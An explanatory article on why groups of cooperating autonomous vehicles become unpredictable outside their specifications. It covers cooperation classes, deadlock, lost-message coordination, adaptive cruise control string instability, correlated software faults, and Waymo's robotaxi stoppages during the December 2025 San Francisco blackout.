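# Predictability of cooperating autonomous systems outside their specified rules

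## What does it mean to be outside the specified rules?

An autonomous system is a machine or program, such as a driverless car, drone or warehouse robot, that chooses its own actions without a person directing each one. These systems increasingly work side by side, and some exchange messages to help one another. Their engineers write down what each system must do and under which conditions. The systems' behaviour is usually easy to predict while those conditions hold. It may not be when they don't, and a group of systems can then surprise even people who understand each one.

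Suppose two driverless cars reach a junction at the same moment, one from the south and one from the east, and a power cut has put out the traffic lights, as one did in parts of San Francisco in December 2025. Under section 21800 of California's Vehicle Code, as reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), a human driver who comes to inoperative signals must stop, and may go on with caution when it is safe. The next paragraph of the section, in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, requires the vehicle on the left to yield to the one on its right if the two enter from different highways at the same time. The car from the east is on the other car's right, so it goes first.

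An engineer could copy that rule into the cars' specification, the written statement of what a system must do and under which conditions. The line might read, "At a dark signal, stop, then yield to any vehicle on the right that arrived at the same time." This line depends on several assumptions, which are conditions about the world or other systems that must hold for a guarantee to hold. The car has to distinguish a dark signal from one hidden behind a truck. Both cars have to compute the same order of arrival. The other car also has to follow the same rule, which a human driver in a hurry may not do.

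Engineers group the broadest of these assumptions into the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which an automated system is designed to work. A robotaxi's ODD might be the mapped streets of one city, in any weather but snow, at up to 65 km/h. A robotaxi that meets a dark traffic signal on a dry, mapped street can be inside its ODD and still be in a situation that its rules do not fit.

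The two cars at the junction should not collide, and both should eventually get across. The first requirement is a safety property, which means that something bad never happens. The second is a progress property, also known as liveness, which means that something good eventually happens. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Joseph Sifakis (2026) similarly distinguishes between goals that a system must maintain continuously, such as avoiding collisions, and goals that it reaches and then sets aside, such as completing a parking manoeuvre. Meeting either kind of requirement does not guarantee the other. For example, two cars that stop at the line and stay there forever never collide, but they also never get across.

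### Cooperation and its four classes

The yield-to-the-right rule does not require cars to communicate. Each car checks its right-hand side and acts. António Casimiro and colleagues, who design safety architectures for vehicles, call this coordination by pre-set rules. They reserve the word "cooperation" for systems that actively help each other towards a common goal, usually by exchanging messages. Vehicles exchange these messages by V2X (vehicle-to-everything communication), which uses radio links between vehicles and between vehicles and roadside equipment. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) instead defines cooperative vehicles as those that share information and coordinate their actions but do not rely on each other to reach their own goals. It places most fleet operations in a separate "collaborative" category.

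SAE International, an engineering society that publishes many of the car industry's standards, sorts cooperation into four classes in its document J3216, first issued in 2020. The current edition is SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025). In Class A, status-sharing, a vehicle or roadside device transmits its own state and what its sensors pick up, and receivers may use the information or ignore it. FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary that reproduces the standard's definitions, gives the example of a device at a crosswalk that alerts nearby cars to an approaching pedestrian. In Class B, intent-sharing, the sender also transmits its plans. In an example from FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2025), a car on a highway announces a lane change and another car slows down to make room.

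Class C is agreement-seeking. Specific vehicles exchange a series of messages to propose, accept or reject a joint plan, such as a coordinated merge. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (2023) gives the examples of cooperative overtaking, letting another car pass and crossing an intersection. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) contrasts class B, "What I plan to do", with class C, "What I want you to do". In practice, the boundary is blurry. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* also counts as agreement-seeking protocols in which vehicles only broadcast trajectories, but include ones they would prefer, expecting others to make room. The vehicles then have to infer agreement from one another's plans.

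In class D, prescriptive cooperation, an authorised party directs specific actions and the receiving vehicles carry them out. SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a merge that roadside infrastructure directs. *CoSafe* (2026) describes a more selective version, in which a roadside unit collects each car's state and planned path but sends a replacement path only to the cars it has flagged as unsafe.

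The four classes matter for predictability mainly because of the obligations they place on each party, which are limited. A class B message is a forecast that does not commit the sender. FAME notes that even in class C, a vehicle may depart from the plan if circumstances require, and that every vehicle must drive competently whatever the others do. Only class D involves a commitment to comply, which FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025) traces to a prior understanding between the parties about when a vehicle will obey. SAE adds that nothing in the standard should suggest that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe. A designer who makes safety depend on a message is therefore adding an assumption that is not in the standard.

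### Exact actions and bounds

Engineers usually use "predictability" in a weaker and more useful sense than the ability to say what a system will do next. *System Design in the Era of IoT* (Sifakis, 2018) defines it as the degree to which one can assert qualitative or quantitative properties of a system. "The car enters the junction at 12:04:07" and "the car never enters while another vehicle is crossing" are both such properties, and one can sometimes be sure of the second while having no idea whether the first is true.

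His example is a program's running time. Nobody can give the exact figure on a modern processor, because memory caches and similar devices make even simple instructions take varying amounts of time. Engineers instead compute a worst case and a best case. They start with a model of the hardware and software that is simple enough to analyse and whose extremes lie outside the real ones. The analysis then approximates again, which pushes the computed bounds further out. The bounds are safe because the true running time always falls between them, but on sophisticated hardware they can be too far apart to be useful in practice.

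The same reasoning applies to a car near the junction. Suppose it travels at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), can brake at 8 m/s² and can accelerate at 3 m/s². Under full braking it stops after 10² / (2 × 8) = 6.25 metres, which takes 1.25 seconds. Under full acceleration it covers 10 × 2 + ½ × 3 × 2² = 26 metres in two seconds. So if the car only moves forward along its lane, in two seconds it will be between 6.25 and 26 metres further on, whatever the software does.

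That interval is too wide for another car to plan around, and rules exist largely to shrink it. A rule against speeding up near junctions lowers the upper end to 20 metres. A rule to halt at a stop line 8 metres ahead leaves an interval less than two metres long. But a bound holds only while whatever produced it still applies. If the car stops at that line only for a red light, and the light is dark, the limit of 8 metres disappears. The limit of 26 metres remains, because it came from the motor and not from the rule. Roughly the same thing happens whenever a system leaves its specification. Some claims about it remain true, and it takes skill to work out which ones.

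### When each car is predictable and the group is not

The yield-to-the-right rule works for two cars, but it fails when four arrive at once, one on each arm of the junction, all going straight on. Every car has another on its right, so every car yields and none moves. This is a deadlock, a state in which each system waits for another. All four cars have behaved exactly as specified, yet the progress property fails even though the safety property holds. The statute covers two vehicles entering at the same time, and applying it pair by pair to four produces a circle of cars yielding to one another. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* gives priority to whoever arrives first, which doesn't help when all four arrive together.

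Deadlock is a definite outcome that anyone who had considered the case of four cars could have predicted. An engineer might then add a rule that a car that has waited five seconds creeps forward, and stops again if it detects another car moving. Each car is still fully predictable on its own, because its next action follows from the positions of the others and the reading of its clock. If the four clocks agree, all the cars creep forward, detect movement and stop, then do the same five seconds later. Computer scientists call this constant activity without progress a livelock. If one clock runs a fraction of a second ahead, that car gets through. Which of these happens depends on timing differences that the specification does not mention and that a bystander could not measure.

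Sifakis states that a system of many agents spread over a wide area can deadlock or livelock even if each agent has been shown to be safe on its own, because the properties of the whole do not necessarily follow from those of its parts. He adds that a vehicle that strictly prioritizes its own progress can contribute to a traffic jam or a deadlock in heavy traffic without violating any of its own requirements.

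Groups can still be predictable in some respects. In the creeping example, designers could build the cars so that at most one is ever in the middle of the junction. They could then be confident of that limit without knowing which car will go first or when. But they would have to establish the limit for the whole group, because certifying each of the four cars separately would not guarantee it.

### Three ways for rules to run out

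A system can be outside its specified rules because no rule applies, or because the rule that applies rests on a false assumption. It can also be outside them when several rules conflict, or when several people entitled to give orders give conflicting ones.

A system can meet a situation for which its specification has no rule. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) opens with a television image from Japan in 2011 of motorists who meet a tsunami wave, make U-turns and drive away. No ordinary list of driving rules covers a tsunami. Gaps can also occur in mundane situations. The yield-to-the-right provision in section 21800 expressly excludes vehicles that approach each other from opposite directions when one of them is turning left (FindLaw), so a human driver has to look elsewhere for the rule on left turns. A specification based only on this section would have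 no rule for something that happens at most junctions all day.

A false assumption is more dangerous, because the rules still produce answers. Marron and colleagues mention a car trained to drive on the right that finds itself in a country where people drive on the left. Its rules about which side to keep to and where to expect oncoming traffic still apply, but they all give wrong answers, and the car cannot detect this unless its designers have built in a check on the assumption itself. Similarly, a car at the dark junction might stop, find nobody on its right and set off, assuming that cross traffic will stop too, when a driver who has not noticed the dead signal comes through at full speed.

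Instructions conflict when a police officer walks into the junction and waves the southern car forward while the yield rule gives priority to the other car. Sifakis reproduces a list of 28 competencies for self-driving cars from the California PATH project. One is to follow local and state driving laws. Another is to follow police officers and first responders who control traffic, and this entry gives them priority by describing them as "overriding" the traffic control device. Two further entries cover construction workers with signs and citizens who direct traffic after a crash, but neither includes any such word. If a worker holds up a stop sign while a passer-by beckons the car forward, the car cannot satisfy the whole list.

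Cooperation creates more conflicts of this sort. According to FAME, both transport authorities and fleet operators may direct vehicles under class D, so one robotaxi could receive a different instruction from each. The conflict among the four cars that all yield to the right is less visible because each car has a single clear rule, but when all four follow their rules, none can move.

Pinto (2023), in *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, reports a different classification, in which requirements may be incomplete, ambiguous or unsatisfiable. Incomplete requirements correspond well to having no rule, and unsatisfiable ones to conflict. False assumptions fit better under the same scheme's runtime uncertainties, which include unpredictable environments and inaccurate estimates of the state of the world. Marron and colleagues formally define an object, event or state as unexpected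 for a system if the system has no representation of the concept it belongs to, or has one but cannot match the object, event or state to it at run time. The tsunami meets the first condition, and a police officer whose raincoat hides the uniform meets the second. Conflicts fit this definition less well, because a car may classify the officer, the signal and the other vehicle correctly and still have no consistent instruction.

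### Why someone will always have missed something

Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, compares a thermostat, an automatic shuttle train, a chess-playing robot, a soccer-playing robot and a driverless car. The thermostat's environment is a room and a heater, and it switches between two modes at two temperatures. The rules of chess and soccer are fixed and everyone understands them. On the road, other agents come and go unpredictably, traffic rules are hard to formalise, and the goals of individual cars may conflict. Pinto describes the same shift from the designer's side. A traditional controller works within an envelope, a set of limits on physical quantities, and takes a short list of well-defined commands. When a system has to interpret its surroundings and goals itself, designers cannot easily bound either at design time.

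Could enough effort close the gap? Assaf Marron and David Harel of the Weizmann Institute of Science, with Lior Limonad of IBM Research and Sarah Pollack of the Davidson Institute, say no, and give five reasons in their paper:

1. People will invent new objects and systems after the car is on the road, and its owner may not install the updates that deal with them.
2. To save time and money, developers sometimes leave out unlikely events, and trust to other safeguards such as help from people nearby.
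3. A successful product spreads around the world, and some of its users will live in places that the developers did not know or consider.
4. Rich environments contain many variables and many actors, and no existing tool for testing or verification can work through the exponentially many combinations.
5. Attackers look for vulnerabilities, which by definition are the things the developers did not prepare for.

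This position paper claims only that unpredicted events will always occur. Its argument cannot be used to estimate how often they will occur or how harmful they will be. Some of its reasons are also stronger than others. Leaving out unlikely events is a choice, and a richer company or a stricter regulator could choose otherwise. An operator can avoid unfamiliar places by confining its cars to a few cities, which is one purpose of an ODD. But new kinds of vehicle and attackers will appear in those cities too over time, and a larger design budget will not prevent that.

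According to Sifakis, aviation authorities keep a specification fixed by certifying an aircraft as a product that nobody may later modify, including its hardware, and manufacturers buy enough microprocessors in advance for an estimated fifty years of production. Designers of such systems analyse the dangerous situations, build responses to those the system can handle, and leave the rest to human operators. A driverless car has no human operator, and Sifakis considers its surroundings too open for anyone to forecast every dangerous situation.

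Simple arithmetic illustrates the combinatorial reason. Twenty independent yes-or-no conditions at a junction, such as whether it is raining, whether the signals are out, or whether a parked van blocks the view, combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. A simulator that needed one minute for each combination would take just under two years to run them all. With thirty conditions, it would take more than two thousand years. The count is larger still for a group of vehicles. If four cars share ten conditions and each has ten more of its own, the fifty conditions combine in about 1.1 quadrillion ways.

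A single rule can cover many combinations, though, so a large number of combinations does not necessarily mean a large number of surprises. Suppose that one of the twenty conditions is that something solid stands in the lane ahead. The rule "brake" covers all 524,288 combinations in which this is true, except those in which the road is icy and a lorry is following too closely. Marron and colleagues worry about cases like this, in which several overlooked events occur together. The strength of the fourth reason therefore depends on how often conditions interact, and counting the combinations does not measure that.

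Humans meet new situations all the time and sometimes handle them well, and courts ask afterwards what a reasonable person would have done. In the same spirit, the paper proposes that engineers, rather than give up, equip machines with broad rules, such as slowing down when they cannot interpret what is happening. That rule seems sensible for one car, but four cars that all apply it at the same dark junction may face the same problem again.

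### How many kinds of situation are there?

Perhaps only a few kinds of situation matter. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2024) reduces driving to three types of configuration (an open road, a merge and a crossing), provided that perception works and other road users obey the traffic rules. A million combinations at a junction would then be variants of one problem, and a driver who had mastered it would not need to have met each one.

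This is partly right, since human learners do not practise every junction in the country, but surprises can still come from uneven behaviour within a few familiar types of situation. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) used the same three types to test four open-source autopilots (Apollo, Autoware, and those of the Carla and LGSVL simulators). It included only test cases with at least one safe course of action, and concentrated on the most critical ones, where success should imply success in easier cases. All four autopilots had major defects, and their failures included accidents and traffic violations. The accidents happened mainly as a vehicle switched from approaching carefully to trying to cross, because the autopilot overestimated what the vehicle could do. Random simulation would have had trouble finding these failures,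 since they depend on precise relative positions and speeds.

Sifakis identifies two assumptions behind the grouping. The first is that a driver should make similar decisions in situations that are equivalent in every respect relevant to the decision, so extra cars in a distant lane should change nothing. The second is that a driver who copes with a hard case also copes with a comparable easier one, such as the same vehicles further apart. A rational driver would satisfy both assumptions, but Sifakis reports that AI driving agents do not do so consistently in simulated scenarios. A list of three kinds of situation still describes the road well enough for such agents, but passing a test in one situation is weaker evidence than it seems that an agent will handle others of the same kind.

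The dark junction poses a different difficulty. It is a crossing, so it is not a new type of configuration, and the cars may see everything there is to see. But the signals no longer assign right of way, so there is no good reason to expect other drivers to wait their turn. There may well be few types of configuration, but they come with assumptions about everyone else on the road, and those assumptions can fail at any junction, even on an ordinary street where the only unusual thing is a dark traffic light.

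## How does uncertainty spread through a cooperating group?

When a driverless car stops at a dark traffic light because it cannot predict what other drivers will do, those drivers must then react to a stopped car. The first car's uncertainty can spread this way to vehicles that never came near the light. This section covers four ways uncertainty spreads. Cars can wait for one another in a circle, disagree about a plan after a radio message is lost, amplify a small change of speed as it passes down a line, or all make the same mistake because they run the same software.

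### Waiting in a circle

Engineers study deadlocks by drawing a wait-for graph, with a dot for each car and an arrow from each car to the one it is waiting for. For the four cars that all yield to the right, the arrows run

south → east → north → west → south

The arrows form a closed loop, called a wait-for cycle. If any car eventually moved, one would have to move first. But the rule lets a car move only after the car on its right has left, so no car can be first, and none ever moves.

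If the western arm is empty, the northern car has nobody on its right and goes. The eastern car can then go, followed by the southern one. The southern car first has to wait for the car on its right whether or not the western arm is empty, so it cannot tell from that alone whether it is in a queue or a deadlock.

A cleverer rule does not help if all four cars still compute the same action at the same moment, as the cars that crept forward together did. The cars have to differ in some way, such as by a serial number, a random draw or an instruction from outside.

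Suppose every few seconds each of the four cars edges forward with a probability of one in four, and backs down if it sees another car do the same. The chance that exactly one car edges forward on a given try is 4 × ¼ × (¾)³ = 27/64, or about 42%. The chance that the group is still stuck after ten tries is (37/64)¹⁰, or about 0.4%.

Safety monitors that keep two cars from colliding can also cause a deadlock. *CoSafe* describes two driverless cars whose planned paths conflict at a junction without signals. Each car's monitor takes over and prevents a collision, but neither has enough information about the scene to determine which car should yield, so both cars end up waiting. The paper attributes many failures in mixed traffic to decisions that are "locally reasonable yet jointly incompatible", and its remedy is a roadside unit that tells one car to go.

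Uncertainty can also spread along the arrows without a cycle. In the three-car case, suppose the northern car stops because it cannot identify a plastic bag in the road. The eastern car waits for the northern one and the southern car waits for the eastern one, although neither has detected the bag. A person watching the southern car would have trouble explaining why it does not move.

No single car can recognise the four-car deadlock if it knows only which car it is waiting for, but combining what all four know reveals it. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses call this distributed knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know the fact. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) uses deadlock as an example, and describes detecting it as turning distributed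 knowledge into something that at least one member knows. The obvious way to do that is to let the cars communicate.

### Lost messages

Radio messages can be lost when a lorry blocks the signal or two vehicles transmit at once. These losses matter because the sender doesn't always detect them, and their consequences aren't obvious.

Suppose two lorries are driving one behind the other and can save fuel by closing up. The rear lorry will shorten its gap to 8 metres, and in return the front one will brake no harder than 3 m/s² except in an emergency that it announces first. If only the rear lorry changes over, the front one could still brake at full force with 8 metres between them. If only the front lorry changes over, it limits its braking but the lorries save no extra fuel. So the change must happen in both lorries at the agreed time, or in neither.

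The front lorry sends "Change over at noon." It will not change over without confirmation that the message arrived, so the rear lorry sends an acknowledgement. But the rear lorry has no confirmation that the acknowledgement arrived. If it did not arrive, the front lorry will stay in its normal mode, so the rear lorry needs an acknowledgement of the acknowledgement, and so on.

Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem or the two generals problem, which Jim Gray formalised in 1978. In the original story, two generals on opposite hills can win only if they attack together, and their one messenger may get captured in the valley between them. In Halpern and Moses's version, the generals never attack even though the messenger gets through every time.

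To prove this, suppose that some procedure works, and take the run in which both lorries change over after the fewest delivered messages. The sender of the last message changes over without finding out whether it arrived, so the sender would have changed over even if it had been lost. The two lorries always act together, so the receiver would also have changed over without it. But then they could have changed over after one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the choice of the fewest. That number must therefore be zero, in which case the rear lorry has never heard of the plan. *Common knowledge revisited* states that any correct protocol for the problem guarantees that neither general ever attacks.

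The lorries lack common knowledge of the plan, which would require that both know the plan, both know that both know it, and so on without end. According to Halpern and Moses, each delivered message adds at most one of these levels, so no finite number of messages can produce common knowledge.

The theorem rules out certainty, but engineers often don't need it. Suppose the front lorry sends three copies of its message and changes mode regardless. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of getting lost, the probability that the lorries end up in different modes is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. With six copies, it falls to one in a million. The actual risk can be higher because losses are often not independent, and whatever blocks the first copy will often block the next five.

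In the 1990s, George Varghese and Nancy Lynch studied the case where message losses follow the worst possible pattern and the participants can use random numbers. In their procedure, one vehicle draws a secret whole number between 1 and R, where R is the number of rounds of messages, and attaches it to the messages it sends. Each vehicle also keeps a count, which reaches 1 when it has received everyone's starting position, 2 when it has received confirmation that all the others have reached 1, and so on. At the end, a vehicle acts if it has the secret number and its count is at least as high. The counts of any two vehicles differ by at most one, so they disagree only if the secret number equals the higher count, which has a probability of at most 1/R.

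Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, proved that no procedure can guarantee a probability of disagreement below 1/R, improving on the earlier lower limit of 1/(R + 1). The chance that a given vehicle acts must be 0 if no messages arrive and 1 if all of them arrive. The proof connects these two cases by a chain of R steps, and at each step one of two vehicles cannot tell the situation before from the situation after. If the two may disagree with a probability of at most ε, the chance of acting can rise by at most ε per step. It must rise from 0 to 1 over R steps, so ε must be at least 1/R.

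The chance of disagreement falls slowly as rounds are added. In the worst case, ten rounds leave a 10% chance, and reducing it to one in a million would take a million rounds, or almost 28 hours at a tenth of a second each. The worst case assumes a malicious opponent who chooses exactly which messages to destroy, so real vehicles facing ordinary interference should usually do much better. But sending more messages cannot guarantee agreement under every pattern of loss.

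The structure of the plan matters more than the number of acknowledgements. Suppose the eastern car at the junction sends "I will wait until you have crossed" and waits whether or not the message arrives. The southern car crosses if it receives the message; otherwise both cars wait, which causes a delay but no collision. The theorem matters where both parties must change together and a one-sided change is dangerous, as with the lorries.

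Vehicles that drive close together in a group share settings, such as how hard any of them may accelerate. Morales-Ponce, Schiller and Falcone (2014) point out in *Cooperation with Disagreement Correction in the Presence of Communication Failures* that a lost message can leave some vehicles on an old setting without the others knowing. Their protocol does not guarantee that the vehicles always agree, but it limits how long a disagreement can last.

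A lost message also leaves its intended receiver with old information. The car in the previous section's example drives at 10 m/s, brakes at up to 8 m/s² and accelerates at up to 3 m/s². Until it has had time to stop, the stretch of road where it might be is ½ × (8 + 3) × t² = 5.5t² metres long, where t is the number of seconds since its last message. That is 5.5 centimetres after a tenth of a second and 5.5 metres after a full second, a hundred times as much after ten times as long. *A Robust Cooperative Vehicle Coordination Framework for Intersection Crossing* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a junction controller that fills such gaps with predicted positions and lets the vehicles in the most urgent situations report first. The predictions keep the controller working, but they can be wrong if a car has braked since its last message.

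### A dip that grows

Cars can affect one another without radio. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) measures the distance to the car in front and adjusts speed to keep a chosen gap. Suppose the first car in a line using ACC briefly slows by 1 m/s, and each follower slows by 10% more than the car ahead of it. The first follower slows by 1.1 m/s, the second by 1.21 m/s, the tenth by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 m/s, and the twentieth by about 6.7 m/s. If each follower instead slowed by 10% less than the car ahead, the tenth would slow by only about 0.35 m/s.

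A line of vehicles is string stable if a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one vehicle to the next. Cars that are each stable on their own can still form a line that is not string stable. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) shows this with a simple, long-used car-following model. Its two parameters are the car's target time gap T and the time τ it takes to adjust its speed. A single car behind a steady leader always settles into steady following, whatever the two values, but a line of cars is string stable only if T is at least 2τ.

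For example, take a gap of 1.4 seconds and an adjustment time of 1.2 seconds. In this model the factor by which the worst kind of disturbance grows per car is

1 / √(1 − (1 − T/2τ)²)

whenever T is below 2τ. With these values it comes to 1.10, which is the 10% growth of the example above, for a disturbance that repeats about every 13 seconds. An engineer who tested one such car behind a steady leader would see it return to its proper gap every time. The defect would show up only behind a leader whose speed varied, and the gap would have to be 2.4 seconds to remove it.

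In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested whether real cars behave like this, using seven models from the 2018 model year, from two manufacturers. Over more than 1,200 miles in total, the test cars used ACC to follow a car that drove a set pattern of speeds. The researchers could not inspect the manufacturers' software, so they fitted a mathematical model to each car's behaviour and analysed that. In this analysis, all seven were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest gap setting.

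The answer for one of the seven adaptive cruise control (ACC) systems was also checked with real cars. Seven identical cars followed a leader at 50 mph with the shortest gap setting, and the leader slowed quickly to 44 mph. Each car braked more than the one in front. The last one slowed by about 25 mph, which took it below the minimum speed for its ACC, so the system switched itself off and handed control to the driver. The drop in speed grew from 6 to 25 mph over seven cars, or about 23% per car. The fitted model had predicted a smaller drop that would have left the last car's ACC on.

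The handover is the most interesting part for predictability, because a harmless change of speed by the front car led to a change of driver in the last car. The car ahead was the only thing in the last car's surroundings that explained the handover.

Only one car model was used in the eight-car run, and the conclusion about the other six comes from fitted equations. Instability also does not mean that every disturbance grows. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, an earlier study of a single luxury electric car, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) calculated that a moderately long line of such cars could damp some disturbances even though the system was string unstable.

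Later experiments mostly found the same instability. Korbmacher and colleagues review a 2021 test that found it in ten cars on a Hungarian proving ground, and a drive of almost 500 km on public roads in which lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable and risked collisions. Longer gap settings helped in some of the other tests. They conclude that the ACC systems then on sale were not string stable because manufacturers had prioritized comfort and smooth driving, which made the systems slow to respond.

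The work from 2026 relies largely on older recordings and simulation, so it does not settle how the newest cars behave in a line. In *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026), Geffen, Shang and colleagues used OpenACC, a public collection of European test drives, and found that electric cars on ACC drove more smoothly than cars with combustion engines. However, they compared pairs of cars, which does not show whether a longer line would be stable. *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (2026) simulated four cars with redesigned controllers following a lead car whose motion came from the same collection. The stop-and-go waves disappeared, which suggests that disturbances grow along a line because of how manufacturers tune these systems, and that manufacturers could prevent this.

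In *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026) fitted a car-following model to more than ten million four-second stretches of recorded driving, some of it by Waymo's vehicles. They then calculated how disturbances would pass through lines of 100 cars. At 10 m/s (36 km/h), in the worst mixtures of human and automated vehicles, a disturbance could grow by a factor of about 3.5 from one end of the line to the other. At 20 m/s the factor was about 1.4, and at 30 m/s it was below 1.05.

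Growth of 3.5 times over 99 followers is only about 1.3% per car, far below the 23% in the eight-car test. The two figures are hard to compare because the 23% comes from a single model of car at its shortest gap, and the 1.3% comes from calculations across many vehicles and drivers. Still, an overshoot of 1.3%, which no test of a single car would treat as a fault, grows into a serious slowdown over a hundred cars.

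Lyu and colleagues also found that growth was worst when there were many automated vehicles driving next to one another. Alternating them with human drivers partly interrupted it, because different followers amplify different frequencies. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* that human inconsistency is itself useful. In their experiment in Hefei, China, a line of 25 human drivers absorbed small disturbances, whereas a simulated line of ACC cars with settings from the tests by Gunter and colleagues produced six separate waves of slow traffic.

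That comparison is between real people and simulated machines, and people do not always perform so well. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2008 Japanese experiment in which 22 human drivers on a circular track created a traffic jam without any outside cause. It is safer to conclude only that a line of identical followers repeats the same small error at every position.

### The same mistake in every car

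Safety calculations often multiply probabilities. Suppose two driverless cars approach a junction that a cyclist is crossing, and each radios the other what it sees. The pair overlooks the cyclist only if both cars do. If each car misses a cyclist once in 1,000 encounters, the chance that both do is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. By this calculation, sharing what they see makes the cars a thousand times less likely to overlook the cyclist.

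Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If both cars run the same software, and it fails to recognise a cyclist towing a kayak, then when one car misses the cyclist, the other probably will too. In the extreme case, both cars always fail together, so the chance that both fail is one in 1,000, the same as for one car.

Real cars will fall somewhere in between. Suppose a tenth of each car's errors come from faults in the shared software, and the rest from things that affect one car only, such as a dirty lens. The shared faults contribute 0.0001 to the chance that both cars fail together. The individual faults contribute about 0.0009 × 0.0009, or 0.0000008. The total is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the figure we get by multiplying the two cars' error rates as if all their errors were independent. Almost all of that total comes from the shared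 faults, so halving the individual errors with better lens wipers would barely change it.

The difference is even larger for a fleet. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a one in 1,000 chance of stopping on a given day because it can't handle a situation. If the causes are independent, an average of one car stops per day, and the chance that ten or more stop on the same day is roughly one in nine million. If the only cause is instead a shared fault, triggered by a condition that affects the whole city one day in 1,000, all 1,000 cars stop on that day and none stop on the others.

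| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of stopped cars per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that ten or more stop on the same day | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cars stopped on the worst day in 1,000 | usually about 5 | 1,000 |

Both fleets average the same number of stops per car, so a regulator who looked only at that figure could not tell them apart. Several hundred quiet days would not be very reassuring either, since a fleet with the shared fault would most likely have had them too.

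Cars with identical software can still fail differently, because they detect the same cyclist from different angles and at different moments, and one may get a better view. Failures can also be shared across different software, since two companies may buy the same map or train their systems on similar data. The share of failures that vehicles have in common should therefore be measured, not assumed to be a tenth or some other convenient figure. Uniform software also has a practical benefit, because a company that finds a shared fault can repair every car with one update.

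A shared operator connects cars in much the same way. If a thousand cars stop at the same time, they may all request remote assistance from the same few dozen people. A car that needs only a ten-second answer to move may then have to wait behind cars on the other side of the city.

### What spreads without radio

Of the four problems, only disagreement over a joint plan requires messages between vehicles. Deadlock requires a shared piece of road and a rule that makes each car wait for another, and growing dips require a shared lane in which each car reacts to the one ahead. Switching off the radio would therefore prevent only the disagreement, and it would remove some of the best remedies for the other problems. Cars that cannot communicate have trouble discovering that they are waiting in a circle. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, cooperative cruise control, in which cars also exchange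 data by radio, is in theory the most effective way to make a line of cars string stable.

Cars that run the same software can fail together even if they never share a road. Two cars in different cities that have never exchanged a message can fail in the same minute if both received the same update overnight.

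## What happened when robotaxis met situations outside their rules?

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has had failures that involved many of its robotaxis at once, and two of these failures are publicly documented in detail. Its cars run largely the same software and call on the same remote assistance staff, who advise the cars but don't steer them. There is no public sign that the cars negotiate manoeuvres with one another. The two cases are therefore good evidence of how failures spread through a group with shared parts, but weak evidence about cooperation by radio message.

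### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported its cars' behavior during the outage in a 30 January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services in the state.

The cars had a rule for dark traffic signals. Waymo designs them to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, which is close to what Californian law requires of human drivers. In some cases, such as a blackout, a car also requests confirmation from remote assistance that it is safe and appropriate to go, and stays where it is until a person answers, which usually happens promptly. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the outage, that it had introduced these checks out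 of caution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo detected the first dark traffic signals at around noon, and for several hours its cars got through them without notable trouble. At about 3 PM it began to call some cars back to the depot, but only because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 PM the cars began sending far more confirmation requests than normal, and the remote assistants took longer to answer. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 PM Waymo suspended its ride service and began parking cars or bringing them back faster. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

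Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent at least some time in the area without power. They had 1,593 stoppages, an average of 1.9 per car. The Commission defines a stoppage as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance. More than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counts at least 63 manual retrievals, which agrees with Waymo's percentage, since 4% of 1,593 is just under 64. But in its account of a city hearing on 2 March 2026, SFCTA also said that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. This almost certainly confuses stops with vehicles, because Waymo had only 829 cars in the area all day, and a car that stopped three times counted as three stops.

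The Commission had asked how long the cars stood still, but Waymo's filing gives no durations. Under the definition, each stop lasted at least two minutes, so the fleet stood still for at least 3,186 minutes in total, or about 53 hours. The real total could be several times that. At the hearing in March, company representatives declined to disclose how long disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic.

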